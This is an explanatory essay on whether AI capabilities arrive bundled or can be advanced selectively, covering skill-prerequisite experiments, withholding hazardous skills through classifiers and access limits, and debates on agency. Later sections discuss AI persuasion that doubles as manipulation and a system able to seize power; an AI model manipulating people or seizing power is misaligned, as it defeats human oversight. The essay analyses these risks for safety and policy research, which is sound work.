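# Whether AI capabilities can be advanced separately: evidence on general-purpose training and specialised systems

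## What it means for AI capabilities to come bundled

AlphaFold, an AI system made by the company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It works from a protein's amino acid sequence alone, as the cell biologist James Rothman explains in *Starting at Go* (2023). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented the system, which solved a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. AlphaFold can do almost nothing else. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, and nobody expects a better version to do so.

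The models behind chatbots can gain skills they were not explicitly trained for. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

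Bundling is the tendency of several capabilities to arrive together when developers train or improve a model. The opposite, selective advancement, would mean improving a chosen capability while holding back others, especially hazardous ones. AlphaFold is a specialised model, trained for a single kind of task, while Claude is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and used for many unrelated tasks. The border is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, lists the later AlphaFold 3 among general-purpose systems because researchers can adapt such models to tasks like predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides. But those tasks all concern biological molecules, so for the question of bundling, AlphaFold 3 is much closer to a specialised model.

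### Why the order of progress matters

The strategy of "differential technological development" works only if bundling is absent or weak. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built whatever governments do, because bans get broken, and that for the most dangerous inventions a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order.

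Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, in which governments advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from older ones. They propose advancing defensive technologies, technologies that make risky ones safer, and substitutes for risky ones. For this to work, people must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both conditions sometimes hold, and name AI as a field where the approach looks promising.

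Bundling threatens the condition about timing. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, argues in a separate chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, that some technologies cannot come before others, as the telegraph could not come before electricity. But he thinks much of the historical order was accidental. In his example, vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. AI capabilities might resemble either case. If whatever makes a model good at repairing software also makes it good at attacking software, developers cannot choose which comes first. Bostrom called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless a responsible country gets them first.

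He did not apply this to the parts of AI. In 2002 he treated superintelligence as one item in the sequence, dangerous in itself but worth reaching early because it would help with other risks. How useful his idea is within AI depends on whether people can speed up or slow down parts of AI separately.

### Capabilities and how models acquire them

A capability is a kind of task that a model can perform to some standard, whether or not its maker lets anyone use it. A hazardous capability is one that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. Many hazardous capabilities also have legitimate uses, and the same request may come from a security engineer or a criminal.

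Agency is the capacity to pursue goals over many steps by planning, acting and correcting course. Part of it lies in the model and part in the surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding: memory, a web browser, and code that feeds the results of each action back to the model. AlphaFold has no agency in this sense, since it receives a sequence and returns a structure. Agency changes what a model can do with its other skills. With enough agency, a model that can explain a cyberattack can also carry it out, without needing a person to do so.

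Developers build general-purpose models in stages, and their control varies from stage to stage. The first stage, pretraining, uses the broadest data. The model learns to predict billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network is the base model. Developers do not choose its skills one at a time, because the single objective of predicting the data covers everything the data contain. They do control the data, and can filter out material they consider dangerous.

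Post-training then shapes the base model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards attempts that score well. The score may reflect human raters' preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right, which makes large-scale practice easier. Developers choose the training tasks, but they can't as easily choose which abilities will improve. When training on one task changes performance on another, the effect is called transfer, and it can be positive or negative.

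According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when a model runs, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. This shift may make it easier to advance capabilities selectively, since more of the progress now comes from tasks that people chose. That depends on how much training on those tasks also improves performance on others.

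### Building without, taking out, withholding

People who ask whether AI capabilities can be separated may be asking whether developers can build one skill without the others, remove an unwanted skill from a model that already has it, or withhold a skill from users while leaving it in the model. These are different questions, but people often cite evidence on one in arguments about another.

Building a model without an unwanted skill means that the skill never arises. Developers can do this by training a new model from scratch on narrow data, or on broad data with the dangerous parts removed. However, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers who want a model for one field today usually start from a general model and train it further on that field. The resulting model may be narrow, but someone had to build the general model first, along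 with its hazards. This is enough separation for a company choosing what to sell, but mostly not for anyone trying to affect the order in which capabilities appear in the world.

Developers can try to remove a skill from a finished model by deleting parts of the network (pruning) or by training the model further so that it loses the skill (unlearning). Michaud and colleagues found that skills are not neatly separated within a network. They pruned small test networks as much as they could while keeping one skill, but a little retraining often restored part of the skill they meant to remove. A model that no longer shows a skill on a test may therefore still have most of it. The effort needed to restore the skill is a better measure of removal than the test score.

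Withholding a capability means restricting access to it without changing the model. The clearest case is from June 2026, when Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences.

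Fable 5 doesn't show that a company can have the coding without the hacking, because Anthropic built both and used safeguards to withhold the hacking. Those safeguards may be good. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside hackers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards across the board. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks that preventing them completely is probably impossible. Withholding also fails if someone steals the model. It can fail more gradually through distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the old one's answers, and Anthropic's classifiers look for that as well. Developers don't need such protections for a skill that the model never had or that they have thoroughly removed.

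AlphaFold shows that developers can build a protein predictor without building a chatbot, but that is no reason to think they can remove a chatbot's knowledge of biology. Likewise, failing to remove a skill from a finished model is only weak evidence that a model trained on different data would also have acquired it.

### Deep and contingent bundling

If capabilities do keep arriving together, there are at least two possible reasons. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives them useful names. Its starting point is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest.

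In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each of them. Capabilities still rise together in this world, but only because customers want models that do everything and companies therefore pay to improve all of them.

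AI capabilities have sometimes advanced separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text and began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the view that this bundling is contingent, though it does not call that evidence strong: Anthropic's models have been strong at agentic work but less exceptional at advanced mathematics.

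The best way to steer the order of progress depends on how deeply AI capabilities are bundled. If bundling is deep, money spent on making general models better at medicine also makes them better at whatever else the underlying ability supports, so nobody can get the benefits first. One could still slow or speed up the whole field, fund specialised systems like AlphaFold, or try to control the order in which people get access instead of the order of development. Project Glasswing took this last approach. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected industry partners and open-source developers so that, as Carlini and colleagues explain, they could begin securing important systems before comparable models became widely available. This is a sort of differential development, but it relies entirely on withholding the model from everyone else.

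If bundling is contingent, steering looks much easier, at least technically. Developers would have to pay for each hazardous skill separately and could choose not to. Regulators could ask what a company trained its models on and use the answer to predict what the models can do. The difficulty would be commercial, because companies pay for coding and agency to meet customer demand, and holding back on those would reduce revenue. Contingent bundling doesn't imply slow progress either. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally in such a world for as long as growth and investment let developers pay for each improvement.

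Bundling could easily be deep for some skills and contingent for others. Writing software and finding flaws in it may draw on the same ability, while reading charts draws on another. In that case, the average strength of bundling across all skills matters less than whether a particular hazardous skill depends on the same abilities as the skills people want. The same policy could therefore work well for virology and fail for cybersecurity.

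### What different kinds of evidence can show

Michaud and colleagues trained tiny networks on an artificial puzzle and found that they learned a complex skill far more readily when the training data also covered the simpler skills it is built from. They caution that the puzzle is fairly contrived, and they mention self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad library of text. Small experiments like this show how deep bundling could arise, but not how much of it exists in a commercial model. Arguments about whether great skill requires agency have a similar limit, because their conclusions about what a task would demand depend on assumptions about the task.

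Test scores cover real models at full size, but they can't show why capabilities rise together, because they would look roughly the same whether the link between capabilities is deep or contingent. Researchers can find out why through controlled experiments, in which they train two copies of a model that differ only in one batch of data and then compare them. Because these experiments are expensive, most use models far smaller than the leading ones, and transfer that is missing in a small model might appear in a large one.

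A single working specialised system is enough to prove that a capability can exist without the others. It doesn't show that the same is true of skills for which nobody has built such a system, and a general model may still overtake it. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models beat dedicated protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, with no explicit training for that task.

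General models already in use show bundling, though outsiders have to take the developer's word for what went into the training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, reports that the model improved substantially at cyber tasks even though the company had deliberately avoided training it on them. This is strong evidence that the skill transferred from other training, but weaker evidence about which training, since a model that learns from a lot of code will also encounter a lot of writing about security. In its system card for the model, Anthropic says only that the skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training".

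Companies' choices about what to build are mainly evidence of what makes commercial sense. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent system in any given field is now usually a general one. This may be because narrow training cannot reach the same level. Or it may be because one model for all customers is cheaper to make and sell than a hundred specialised ones, and nobody has spent a comparable sum on narrow training.

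## Why learning one skill may require learning others

Capabilities could be hard to advance separately because skills build on one another. If a network cannot learn calculus until it has learned algebra, nobody can train it to do calculus without also teaching it algebra. Researchers have studied this kind of dependence mostly in mathematical models and very small networks, where they know exactly which skills the data contain. The simplest of these models treats skills as independent, which makes it a useful baseline.

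### Skills as independent units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn in discrete pieces called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, or a small skill such as continuing a numerical sequence. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a network learns the most frequently useful ones first.

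The model was meant to explain why particular abilities often appear abruptly as developers make networks larger and train them on more data, while the average prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve called a power law. It assumes that the share of predictions that need the *k*th most useful quantum is proportional to *k*^−(α+1), for some positive number α. A network with only the first *n* quanta still does badly on predictions that need any of the others, and adding up their shares gives an avoidable loss proportional to *n*^−α. The network gains each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that its loss falls smoothly. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the number of quanta grows in proportion to the network's size, and loss follows the same power law in size.

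The theory fit real language models only loosely. In Pythia, a family of open models, loss fell with an α of about 0.083, which implies that the frequencies of the quanta should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The team sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same internal machinery, and the group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it. Loss on most individual words improved at several model sizes, not just one, which under the theory means that most predictions draw on several quanta.

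The independence of skills was a simplifying assumption, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that it might make more sense to arrange the quanta in a hierarchy, with some depending on others. If skills were independent, selective advancement would be easy. Developers could leave out the data for a hazardous skill without losing any other skill, and the network would have more room for the rest. General models would have many skills only because their training data require many.

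### When training on one skill speeds up another

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a measurable definition of dependence between skills. It defines a skill as any unit of behaviour with its own data, such that training on some of those data improves performance on the rest. To test whether skill A supports skill B, researchers train one model on B's data alone and another on an even mix of A and B. If the second model reaches a given standard on B with no more data in total than the first, A counts as a prerequisite of B. This test is fairly demanding, because only half of the mixed data are about B.

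A skills graph has an arrow from each prerequisite to the skill it supports. Chen and colleagues call a collection of skills ordered if its graph has some arrows but not every possible one. Training on a skill alone is the best way to teach it when the graph has no arrows, while a random mix of data works as well as any other when every skill supports every other. They found graphs near both extremes. The graph for Alpaca, a set of instructions for chatbots, had 97.4% of the possible arrows when sorted by type of instruction. The graph for a collection of legal texts sorted by source had 3.9%, and the graph for Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks sorted by category, had 42.7%.

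These percentages are not a reliable measure of how strongly skills are bundled. Dividing any dataset at random also produces a complete graph, because every part then contains the same skills. The figure for Alpaca may only mean that instruction types are a poor way to distinguish skills.

The individual arrows are more informative. For the same amount of training, models learning to write questions in Spanish had a 4.1% lower loss when three quarters of their training went to writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages than when they trained only on writing Spanish questions. Some arrows make little logical sense. In three-digit addition, models learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps if they also practised the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without it. So a prerequisite in this sense saves training. Models without it still learned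 the skill, but more slowly or a little less well.

### Combinations that nobody trained

A model that has two skills may also be able to combine them without training on the combination. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued on statistical grounds that this should happen. They assume that each piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a long list. They also separate the prediction error that is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued the text in many ways, from the excess error that comes from misunderstanding. For example, a model that cannot work out whom a pronoun refers to will make bad guesses about the text around it. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on comprehension questions closely track this excess error.

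According to the scaling laws, making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess error, so the model misreads about half as many texts. Because skills are distributed randomly across texts, the remaining misreadings can't all fall on texts that combine, say, metaphor with arithmetic. The model therefore improves at most pairs, triples and larger sets of skills almost as fast as at single skills. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) state the result as a rough rule that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

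A list of 1,000 skills yields more than ten billion sets of four, so most such combinations cannot have appeared in training. Yu and colleagues asked chatbots to write a few sentences on an unusual topic, such as duelling, that displayed several named skills at once, such as metaphor and a statistical syllogism. They estimated that when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded with five skills, at least a third of the successes used a mix of skills and topic absent from its training data.

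If the argument is right, developers gain little by removing texts that combine two skills in a dangerous way while leaving plenty of text about each. They would have to remove the text about one of the skills. It is unclear how far this applies to serious hazards, because real texts do not mix skills at random, and fitting five rhetorical devices into three sentences is very different from combining laboratory techniques. The argument also depends on error falling as models grow, but on some tasks a network trained only on the combination makes no progress.

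### The parity experiment

The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number, so the parity of 1011 is 1. Parity is easy to compute once you know which bits to count. In their 2025 work on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues made the task hard by giving a network inputs with 64 "task bits", most of them irrelevant to the answer. The network had to discover from correct answers alone which ones mattered.

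The experiment uses four non-overlapping groups of four task bits, plus four "control bits" that work as switches. In an atomic task, only one switch is on, and the correct answer is the parity of the corresponding group. In the composite task, all four switches are on, and the correct answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

Learning the composite task directly is very hard because changing any one of the 16 bits flips the answer. A network that has found only 15 of them does no better than guessing, so its score doesn't show that it is close. Training makes small adjustments in whatever direction reduces error, and here almost no direction does. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of bits. An atomic task is the same kind of problem but far smaller, with about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

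Learning the atomic tasks also makes the composite task easier to learn. Suppose the four groups contain 1, 2, 3 and 0 ones. Their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The parity of those four answers is 0, which is also the parity of all 16 bits, since they contain six ones. A network that can already do the atomic tasks therefore only has to learn the parity of four values instead of 16.

None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. When training was split equally among the four atomic tasks and the composite task, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. Those that succeeded typically needed no more than 200 million examples in total, of which at most 40 million were of the composite task.

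These networks had two hidden layers, or intermediate stages of computation, which fits the idea that the first layer computes the parity of each group and the second combines the results. Networks with a single hidden layer succeeded 19 times out of 40 and learned much more slowly. But even they did better than networks trained only on the composite task, so part of the benefit must come from something other than one layer using another's output.

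Some of the networks succeeded, so a network of this kind can represent a 16-bit parity, but it is difficult to find one that does by training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the same gap in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers can easily express functions made of several steps, but learning those functions has repeatedly proved hard. Earlier proofs mostly showed that some function in a large family must be hard to learn. The paper cites recent proofs that training by gradual adjustment has difficulty even with one fixed parity.

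Some narrow skills require training on more than the skill itself, at least in practice. The self-driving cars that Michaud and colleagues mention show that others do not. Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge does not improve accuracy, whereas someone who knows half the vocabulary of a language can translate better than chance, and training can build on that.

### A few prerequisites or everything

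The networks that succeeded trained on four extra tasks, but these were exactly the components of the fifth. If any four extra tasks would also have worked, breadth itself helps, and a system may need general training to do one specialised task well. If not, a developer only needs to identify the right component tasks.

In a small experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two 2-bit parities and one 4-bit parity. When the 4-bit parity covered the same bits as the other two, the network learned it right after them. When it covered four different bits, the network took much longer to learn it, despite practising the same number of tasks, so the help came from the particular prerequisites.

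In the mathematical models in *Physics of Skill Learning*, unrelated skills slow each other's learning. They compete for influence over each adjustment to the network, and the frequent ones dominate, so the rare ones are learned later. In the simplest model, the time needed to learn *n* skills grows in proportion to *n*, but it grows only with the square root of *n* if each skill has its own share of the parameters. The paper cautions that this speed-up may have little practical use, because nobody knows how to divide a task like language modelling into its separate skills.

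Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a related result for a simplified transformer. Their task chains together *k* steps, some of which use information in the question and others knowledge the model must already have. For example, if a question states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, the model must supply the link between quarterbacks and football to say when John plays. If the training data contain only *k*-step problems, a learner that works from statistical averages over the data, a standard stand-in for how networks train, needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with *k*. Adding shorter problems of one, two, four steps and so on reduces this to a polynomial, which grows far more slowly. The shorter problems can come first or be mixed in with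 the long ones.

This gives five kinds of problem for a 16-step task. The theorem requires easier versions of the same task, not unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

A skill's prerequisites can have prerequisites of their own, so the total number required depends on the shape of the hierarchy. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, model a hierarchy in which a network acquires an advanced skill only when it has all of that skill's prerequisites on the level below and has learned at least one relevant concept from text. If every skill above the first level has three prerequisites, a skill on the fourth level requires at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 others. That is few compared with the thousands of skills a general model might have, but many other advanced skills may require the same 39, so a developer who trains them for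 one skill has also trained prerequisites for the others.

This theory does not explain why learning one skill would require learning all the others. Michaud and colleagues sketch a different mechanism that might, by contrasting two views of general models. On one view, a general model is a large collection of circuits, each specific to some task. It should then be possible in principle to build a competent specialist from the relevant circuits, though they had trouble separating skills in practice. On the other view, a general model uses a single algorithm in every field, and a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to make. Parity puzzles are poor evidence for choosing between these views because they offer little for a general algorithm to exploit.

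### Tests on language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that some skills are prerequisites for others in ordinary pretraining. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in pretraining. They counted a skill as having emerged when accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

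Skills emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). Two models trained on quite different data, one weighted towards code and the other towards ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87. How often each skill appears in the data is therefore unlikely to fully explain the order, as it would if skills were independent and equally hard. However, the agreement depended on the fixed threshold, and weakened substantially when the team measured each model against its own best performance.

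In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. A hierarchy of skills would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks simply taking longer to learn. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test whether a composite would still emerge if a component were removed from the training data, and it was this kind of test that made the parity experiment convincing. The 22 exceptions also count against the idea that a model must learn the components first, although some may be artefacts of the threshold or of checking only about every 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

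The researchers could predict a model's progress on a composite task from its progress on tasks that it represents internally in a similar way. The predictions were worse when they were based on simple tasks alone. Composite tasks therefore seem to require something in common beyond their specific prerequisites, perhaps an ability to chain operations together. Such an ability would support a very wide range of skills, including hazardous ones.

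Whether a network learns prerequisite skills first may depend on its data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the model of independent quanta to quanta that depend on one another. In this version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that require it. For instance, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can already square, because it only has to square three times.

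In tests on two-level parity puzzles, networks learned the component tasks first when the composed tasks appeared about as often in the training data. When the composed tasks appeared five times as often as their components, networks learned most of the composed tasks first, apparently directly. Whether a skill has a prerequisite can therefore depend on the mix of training data. Changing the mix probably removes a prerequisite only if the skill is simple enough to learn directly, which the 16-bit parity was not.

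A designer who knows the intermediate steps of a task can teach them to a model directly, so broad data may not be the only way to supply prerequisites. Minniti and colleagues trained a transformer on just 300 examples to write out numbers in English words. It struggled with numbers that have zeros inside them, such as 3002. They wrote a short program for the task, trained a helper network to follow the program's steps, and used the helper's intermediate results as extra targets for the transformer. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7% overall, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with zeros inside. The steps for naming numbers are well known, but nobody could write down the steps for most valuable skills. The team has also not yet tried the method on natural language or on large models.

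### Where a hazardous skill sits

Whether developers can advance a useful skill without a hazardous one depends less on how many prerequisites the useful skill has than on where the hazardous skill sits among them. For example, developers may want a model that can repair software but not attack it. If the model has to learn to attack software before it can repair it, no choice of training data will achieve this. If it has to learn to repair software first, developers can stop there, but much of the training needed for attacking will already be done. If both skills rest on a more basic one, such as following closely what a piece of code does, developers can train one and leave out the other, but the missing skill will take little further training to add.

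The paired training runs that Chen and colleagues used could help tell these cases apart, since they measure how much each skill speeds up learning the other. Their graphs cover tasks like question-writing and addition in models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer would have to repeat the runs for the hazardous skill, at several model sizes. A small model might also show no sign of the skill while already learning what it depends on. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks gradually built up useful internal features while their scores stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

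## Arguments about whether high skill requires agency

High skill could require agency. If a model cannot become an expert in chemistry without also learning to plan, act and correct its mistakes, developers cannot give it that expertise without making it an agent.

The arguments are easier to judge if one asks what the agency is for. A model may need agency to learn a skill, as a Go program improves by playing and seeing what happens. In that case, the skill and the agency are hard to separate. Other skills need agency only when someone uses them, and a person or some simple software can supply it. For example, knowing about a flaw in a bank's software does no harm until somebody carries out the attack. Companies also add agency because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice, but they could leave it out if they accepted the lost sales.

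### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very advanced AI does not have to be an agent. People want AI to perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft, and most tasks have limited goals and durations. General intelligence is the ability to develop new skills, but developing a skill is also a task, or a set of loosely connected tasks such as improving training algorithms, testing and consulting users, and none of these requires competence at everything. A large collection of bounded services, including services that develop new ones, could therefore do whatever people hope to get from a general agent. Such a system could produce agents, but further progress would not require them.

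The argument relies on a distinction between learning and competence. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who loses the ability to form long-term memories. The scientist learns nothing more but can still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. They train a system, freeze it and release it, then collect experience from many copies and train the next version centrally. A system trained by reinforcement learning no longer needs rewards once training ends.

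The distinction is sound, but it gives only limited support to the idea that capabilities can be advanced selectively. A frozen model can still plan and act, because it learned to plan during training. Freezing a model stops it from acquiring new skills through further training, but doesn't let developers choose which skills the original training produces.

Drexler's best example of great skill without agency is translation. A superb translator might draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, yet the job is only to turn one text into another and then stop. But a service with such a narrow task can still have very broad knowledge, including hazardous knowledge, since translating any chemistry text well requires learning a lot of chemistry.

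Drexler also expected that systems for translation, theorem proving, computer hacking and computer security "will or readily could be" largely distinct. This was a poor forecast of what leading companies would sell, since Anthropic's general models write software, attack it and help to defend it. The weaker claim, that developers could build such systems separately if they chose, is still unresolved.

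### Learning by choosing what to learn from

Holden Karnofsky, an early critic of the focus on agents, offered Google Maps as a model for safe AI. Such a "tool" works out which action would best achieve some result and shows it to a user, while an agent also carries it out. If programmers can separate choosing the action from carrying it out, they can always leave out the second step.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that agents will outcompete tools commercially and will also be more intelligent. The essay gives a short proof of the second claim. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent does at least as well as the best tool where acting doesn't help, and better where it does. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof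 is correct for the best possible systems, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is, or whether a developer with a fixed budget would get more from training an agent or a tool.

The more substantial argument is that a learner does better when it can choose its own data. Suppose a model must find the point on a line where one category ends and another begins. It needs on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen examples to locate the point to within a distance ε. If it can choose each example, it can keep halving the interval that contains the point, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) examples. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is about ten examples instead of about a thousand.

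In harder tasks, whether a model can act and see the results may decide whether it learns at all. A dataset of random robot arm movements will probably contain no successful grips, so a model that only studies the dataset has none to imitate. A robot that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can gradually learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which took it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never appeared in human games.

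Branwen uses "agency" very broadly, though. In the essay, a network's actions include choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on next and how large an adjustment to make after each batch. AlphaFold also concentrates on some parts of its input more than others, but it pursues no goals in the world. Most of these choices make learning more efficient without making the finished system pursue goals over many steps, which is the kind of agency that matters for safety.

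Exploring an environment comes closer to agency, but AlphaGo's environment was a Go board. It learned by acting, and afterwards it could still only play Go. The agency needed to learn a skill may therefore be as narrow as the skill itself.

This is less reassuring for general-purpose models. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming, the model often runs code, reads the error messages and tries again, so it practises agency along with programming, in an environment much like the one in which real software runs. By contrast, a model gets most of its broad knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns from data it did not choose. Branwen's argument looked weak when pretraining drove most of the progress, but it looks stronger now that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains come from post-training.

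### Searching for plans that work

Another argument holds that a system that can do groundbreaking science must contain machinery for pursuing goals in general, even if its makers only ever asked it for proofs or blueprints. In hard research, nearly all the sequences of steps that a researcher might try will fail. To find one that succeeds, a system has to predict where each step leads and choose its steps accordingly, and this kind of search works for any specified outcome. Choosing actions by their results is a form of consequentialism, and an online discussion used the phrase "confusingly pervasive consequentialism" because this structure appears in systems that do not look like agents.

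Hard problems plausibly need this sort of search, but it is doubtful that a system that searches within a subject must also search over actions in the world. A chess engine chooses moves entirely by where they lead, but its search never includes distracting its opponent, because it can represent only positions on a board. A system that plans laboratory work would have to represent much more, including equipment, budgets and perhaps the people who approve experiments. The argument is therefore stronger for experimental science than for pure mathematics.

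A reply in the same discussion accepts that such systems would be general, but argues that they could still be better at some tasks than others. Human intelligence is general, but it is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Humans took over the planet without proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An AI might have the opposite profile, with a strong advantage in science and a relative weakness at seizing power. Evolution selected humans heavily for agency, so machines probably could beat them at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic.

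One objection is that people may have left the Riemann hypothesis unproved because few of them cared about it, so a fair comparison would involve a species that had made mathematics its main goal. The reply is also limited, as its author conceded, because a sufficiently capable system could easily seize power even if that were its weakest subject. The reply therefore depends on whether the first systems able to do some vital piece of research are already that capable.

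AI's progress in mathematics is weak evidence for such a profile, because large teams of AI agents have produced some of the recent results. The reply describes a possible period when systems are good enough at research to be useful but not yet good enough at other things to be uncontrollable. Selective advancement of this kind would be a matter of degree and could be temporary.

### Jobs that look narrow

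Some tasks sound limited because their output is limited. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a proposal it attributes to senior people in AI. Under the proposal, an extremely persuasive AI would convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development just by talking to them, without robots or a laboratory.

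If Anyone Builds It argues that superhuman persuasion requires detailed models of people. The AI would have to predict how a wary listener might react to each remark, and steer through those reactions to a conclusion the listener was resisting. The abilities this takes would also work on other problems, and nobody can restrict them to politicians, because training shapes them without anyone designing them. If Anyone Builds It compares expecting such a restriction to training an AI to drive red cars and counting on it being unable to drive blue ones. It adds that people can already make ordinary good arguments, if those would convince politicians, and that an AI that could persuade them when much more than that was needed would have a dangerous ability.

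This is a convincing argument that persuasion is a broad skill. It is a weaker argument that a persuasive system must have goals of its own, because a model that understands people well might only answer questions about them. But breadth alone is enough to bundle the hazards together, since anyone who set out to build only a persuader would also have built an excellent manipulator and probably a good planner.

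The page extends the argument to an AI that only outputs formal proofs. It concedes that the output could be safe, since a simple program can check each proof, but questions whether any theorem would stop another developer from building something dangerous. It suggests that narrow systems are seldom powerful enough to matter, and contrasts Deep Blue, the chess computer that changed little in the economy, with ChatGPT, which changed expectations at once. Two examples can't establish the pattern, and AlphaFold is both narrow and important. But the page sets a much higher standard than usefulness. A narrow system would have to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere, and it could cure diseases without doing that.

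### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a way to get great skill without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). They argue that taking away any one of these would remove most of the risk of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and be able only to estimate probabilities.

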